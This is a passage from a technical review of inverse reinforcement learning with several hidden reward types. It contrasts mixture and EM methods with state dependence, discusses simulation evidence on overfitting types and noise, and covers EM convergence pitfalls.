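Babes-Vroman and colleagues applied EM to this problem in IRL in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011). They grouped demonstrations by the reward behind them and fitted a reward to each group by maximising the likelihood of its trajectories. The analyst had to choose the number of groups. Choi and Kim removed this requirement in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) by using a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each demonstration either joins an existing group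 or starts a new one.

Balazadeh and colleagues allow a continuous range of types, which they call contexts. They point out that infinitely many distributions of contexts may explain the demonstrations equally well. When they know nothing about the form of the distribution, they consider those that fit the data well enough and choose the one closest to a neutral starting distribution, such as the uniform. They aim to give a learner a sensible first guess about a new task, which it revises as it receives rewards. Estimating the true share of people with each reward would require stronger assumptions.

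Some IRL work with several demonstrators assumes that they all share the same reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that watching such experts in sufficiently different environments can determine their reward up to a constant. The result doesn't apply to people who want different things.

*Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content* (Lee, Sudhir and Wang, 2026), the study of serialised fiction described earlier, combined hidden types with adversarial IRL. Using 15 months of reading and payment records, it found that two groups, one that pays for episodes and one that waits for free access, account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

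Each type in *AIRL-Het* has its own reward, policy and discriminator, according to the documentation for econirl, an open-source package that implements the method. The discriminator for type k learns to distinguish that type's policy from everyone's records, with person i's records weighted by qᵢₖ. It still evaluates one step at a time, so it couldn't detect types on its own. Evidence that the same person keeps making similar choices enters through qᵢₖ, which depends on the whole trajectory.

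Lee and colleagues used their estimates to predict what would happen if the platform changed its prices or waiting times. They predicted, for example, that giving a reader free access can increase that reader's later purchases. This is a claim about true state dependence, in which reading a free episode changes what the same person does next. Keen readers also read further and buy more, so the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the estimates separate types of reader.

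According to econirl, the method's adversarial objective provides no standard errors for the reward. An analyst who finds a small effect of past choices within a type therefore has no routine way to tell whether it differs from zero.

### Comparisons with a single reward

Researchers mostly judge these methods by how well they predict actions. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) used EM to group students by the hidden rewards behind their choices of how to work through problems in a tutoring program. With only 53 demonstrations, the method predicted students' decisions better than several alternatives. A later version, which let a demonstrator's reward change partway through a record, outperformed the methods it was compared with on one educational and three medical datasets.

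Better prediction doesn't show that the rewards are right, because a false moving cost also improved prediction in the two-location example. A reward that can change during a record is also hard to interpret, because it could represent a lasting effect of earlier choices, a temporary change in circumstances, or a poor estimate of the student's type.

The econirl simulation *Content consumption with latent viewer types* comes closer to the test we need. Viewers repeatedly choose one of three categories of content or leave. Watching a category makes them tired of it for a while, so past choices truly affect later ones. Half of the viewers are "binge" viewers, who hardly mind repetition (a satiation cost of 0.05), and half are "samplers", who mind it a lot (3.00). The two types also differ in how much they enjoy watching, mind spending time and value variety.

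The simulation covered 250 viewers for 40 periods each. The table shows how far each fitted policy was from the true policy of each type, where 0 means identical and 1 means they never agree. The last column is the simple average of the two distances.

| Method | Distance from binge viewers | Distance from samplers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, two rewards | 0.331 | 0.640 | 0.486 |
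| Adversarial IRL, one reward | 0.364 | 0.960 | 0.662 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL, one reward | 0.094 | 0.892 | 0.493 |

Allowing two rewards clearly improved adversarial IRL, especially for samplers. But maximum causal entropy IRL with one reward described binge viewers much better than the two-reward method did, and the two methods had almost the same average distance. The single rewards probably fitted samplers so badly because samplers leave sooner and so make fewer choices.

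The two-reward method assigned 99.6% of viewers to the correct type, but its policy for samplers was far from the truth. Its policies were much more accurate in econirl's other simulation, which imitates readers of serialised content. There it assigned fewer people correctly, 89.5%, but neither type's policy was more than 0.06 from the truth. The method's accuracy in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be in another.

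Neither simulation reports whether the method recovered the effect of past choices. The viewer study could test this, because its true satiation costs are known. In the pooled data, the viewers who are most tired of a category are mostly binge viewers, who mind it least. Fitting a single reward could therefore make satiation seem almost harmless, which would be a false dependence on past choices of the opposite kind to a habit. Publishing the fitted costs alongside the true ones would show whether this happened and whether using two rewards corrected it.

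### Too many types

An analyst can also correct too much. Baker and Melino simulated spells of unemployment for people with a recorded characteristic whose true effect was 1. In different versions, each person's chance of leaving unemployment fell, rose or stayed constant over time, and people had one type, two types or a continuous range of types. They drew 100 samples for each of the nine combinations and fitted models to 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people at a time, using Singer and Heckman's method to choose the number of types.

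The method worked well when either types or duration dependence was absent and the analyst knew this. When the model was flexible about both, the method failed because it estimated too many types and made them too different from each other, which exaggerated sorting. In the earlier notation, where the pooled hazard is λ(t)M(t), the estimated average type M(t) fell too fast, so the estimated individual hazard λ(t) had to rise to match the data. The attempt to correct for types therefore created spurious positive duration dependence, the opposite of the spurious negative dependence that comes from ignoring them.

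One sample of 500 people shows how this happens. There were two equally common types, and individual hazards truly fell over time. With a single type, the estimated effect of the recorded characteristic was far below 1 and the estimated hazard fell too steeply. After the procedure added two more points, the estimated effect was almost exactly 1, and nearly all the weight was on two points close to the true types. But the likelihood could still rise, so the search continued. It ended with an estimated effect above 1.7 and individual hazards that appeared to rise.

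The estimates improved only slowly with more data. Baker and Melino concluded that, at the sample sizes they studied, researchers would often estimate the effect of recorded characteristics better by ignoring types altogether. They also noted the irony that numerical difficulties, which often make researchers give up the search early, had protected them from the worst of the bias.

A more principled solution is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood for each parameter added to the model. Under the Hannan–Quinn criterion, which Baker and Melino recommend, the penalty per parameter is ln(ln N) for a sample of N people. An extra type has two parameters, its position and its share, so with 5,000 people it must raise the log-likelihood by at least 4.3. In samples of 1,000 with two types and falling hazards, the penalty changed the average estimate of the effect from 1.25 to 0.89. The remaining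 error is smaller and in the opposite direction, because the penalty sometimes removes a real type.

These results also cast doubt on Singer and Heckman's finding that people become more likely to leave unemployment the longer they are unemployed. Baker and Melino suggest that the same bias may explain it. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it shows only that the bias could have produced the finding. Each simulated person had only one spell of unemployment, which makes types and duration dependence especially hard to separate. The bias could be smaller when each person makes repeated choices, but the study did not test this.

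### Noise that looks like different tastes

Fitting a separate reward to each person can mislead, though it may seem to avoid the problem of choosing a number of types. Halperin (2017) shows why in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing*. He simulated mobile phone customers who all had the same reward for using data, and estimated the reward's five parameters from one customer's daily use at a time.

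With ten months of records per customer, the estimates for four of the five parameters had standard deviations nearly as large as their means. The method could reliably tell two customers apart only if they differed by a factor of two or more. The spread shrank with 100 months of records and again with 1,000, but few companies have such long histories. Xu and colleagues had earlier found large differences among 1,000 real customers with nine months of data each. Halperin argued that some or all of these differences could be noise. He didn't reanalyse the data, so the customers may really have differed.

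He recommends fitting the model to groups of customers with similar consumption. But grouping people by their past behaviour can make noise look like differences in type. Suppose everyone tosses a fair coin each day to choose between A and B, and the analyst divides them by which they chose on most of three days. The group that mostly chose A did so 75% of the time and the other group 25%, although everyone is identical. The mixture likelihood avoids this mistake if there are enough people. A quarter of them make the same choice on all three days, as we would expect from a single type, so the best-fitting types are identical.

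Cofler and colleagues could fit a mixture within each of their clusters, because they treat each household's electricity record as one trajectory. The mixture would show whether recent consumption affects later consumption or only identifies the household.

### When real dependence becomes a type

An analyst who fits a mixture model with no term for past choices can mistake real state dependence for differences between types, as Heckman suspected of his 1977 model. Suppose everyone is identical and has a real moving cost of 1.52, so that each person stays put each day with probability 0.82. An analyst fits a model with two types and no moving costs to three-day records, in which 67% of people spend all three days in one place. The best fit has one type that chooses place A with probability 0.88 and another that chooses it with probability 0.12.

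This analyst's error would be the opposite of the pooled model's. If someone forced everyone to spend a day at B, the two-type model would predict that 50% choose A the next day, but only 18% actually would.

The mistake is visible in the order of the days. The two-type model gives the records A, A, B and A, B, A the same probability, 5.5%. In the data, their frequencies are 7.4% and 1.6%, because people with a moving cost rarely go back and forth. A model therefore needs both types and a term for past choices before its estimate of either can be trusted. Using EM does not relax the assumptions needed to separate the two.

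### First states, short records and bad starts

Wooldridge's solution to the initial conditions problem also works with EM, which can keep separate shares for people first seen at A and people first seen at B. For someone with the record A, A, A, the first day gives odds of 9 to 1, and the next two days multiply them by 81, giving 729 to 1 again.

Assuming the same type shares in both groups, those first seen at one location and those first seen at the other, can remove the whole correction, even with three days of records. Suppose the analyst assumes two types with equal and opposite tastes, each making up half of both groups. The maximum-likelihood estimates are then zero for the tastes and 1.52 for the moving cost, exactly the pooled estimate.

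Short records also make it hard to tell who belongs to which type. If people choose their preferred location with probability 0.9, a guess based on three days is right 97% of the time. With a probability of 0.6, it is right only 65% of the time, and reaching odds of 729 to 1 would take about 80 days on average. An analyst can still estimate the rewards from many short records, because EM uses the probability of each type instead of assigning each person to one, but the estimates will be much less precise.

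The algorithm can also stop at the wrong estimates. If the analyst gives both types the same starting reward, every record is equally likely under either type. Everyone then has the same type probabilities, so both refits return the pooled reward and later rounds change nothing. In a model with a moving cost, both estimated types would have the false cost of 1.52.

Starting the types slightly apart usually avoids this trap, but progress can be slow. In the version without moving costs, a small initial gap between the two types more than doubles each round if the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but grows by only 8% a round if they are 0.6 and 0.4. A program that stops when the likelihood barely improves could then stop near the pooled answer, making everyone look alike. Even with well-separated starting guesses, EM may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best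 overall, so analysts run it from several starting points and compare the results. By default, econirl starts from random rewards. It can also start by grouping people by how often they take each action, which typically takes fewer rounds.
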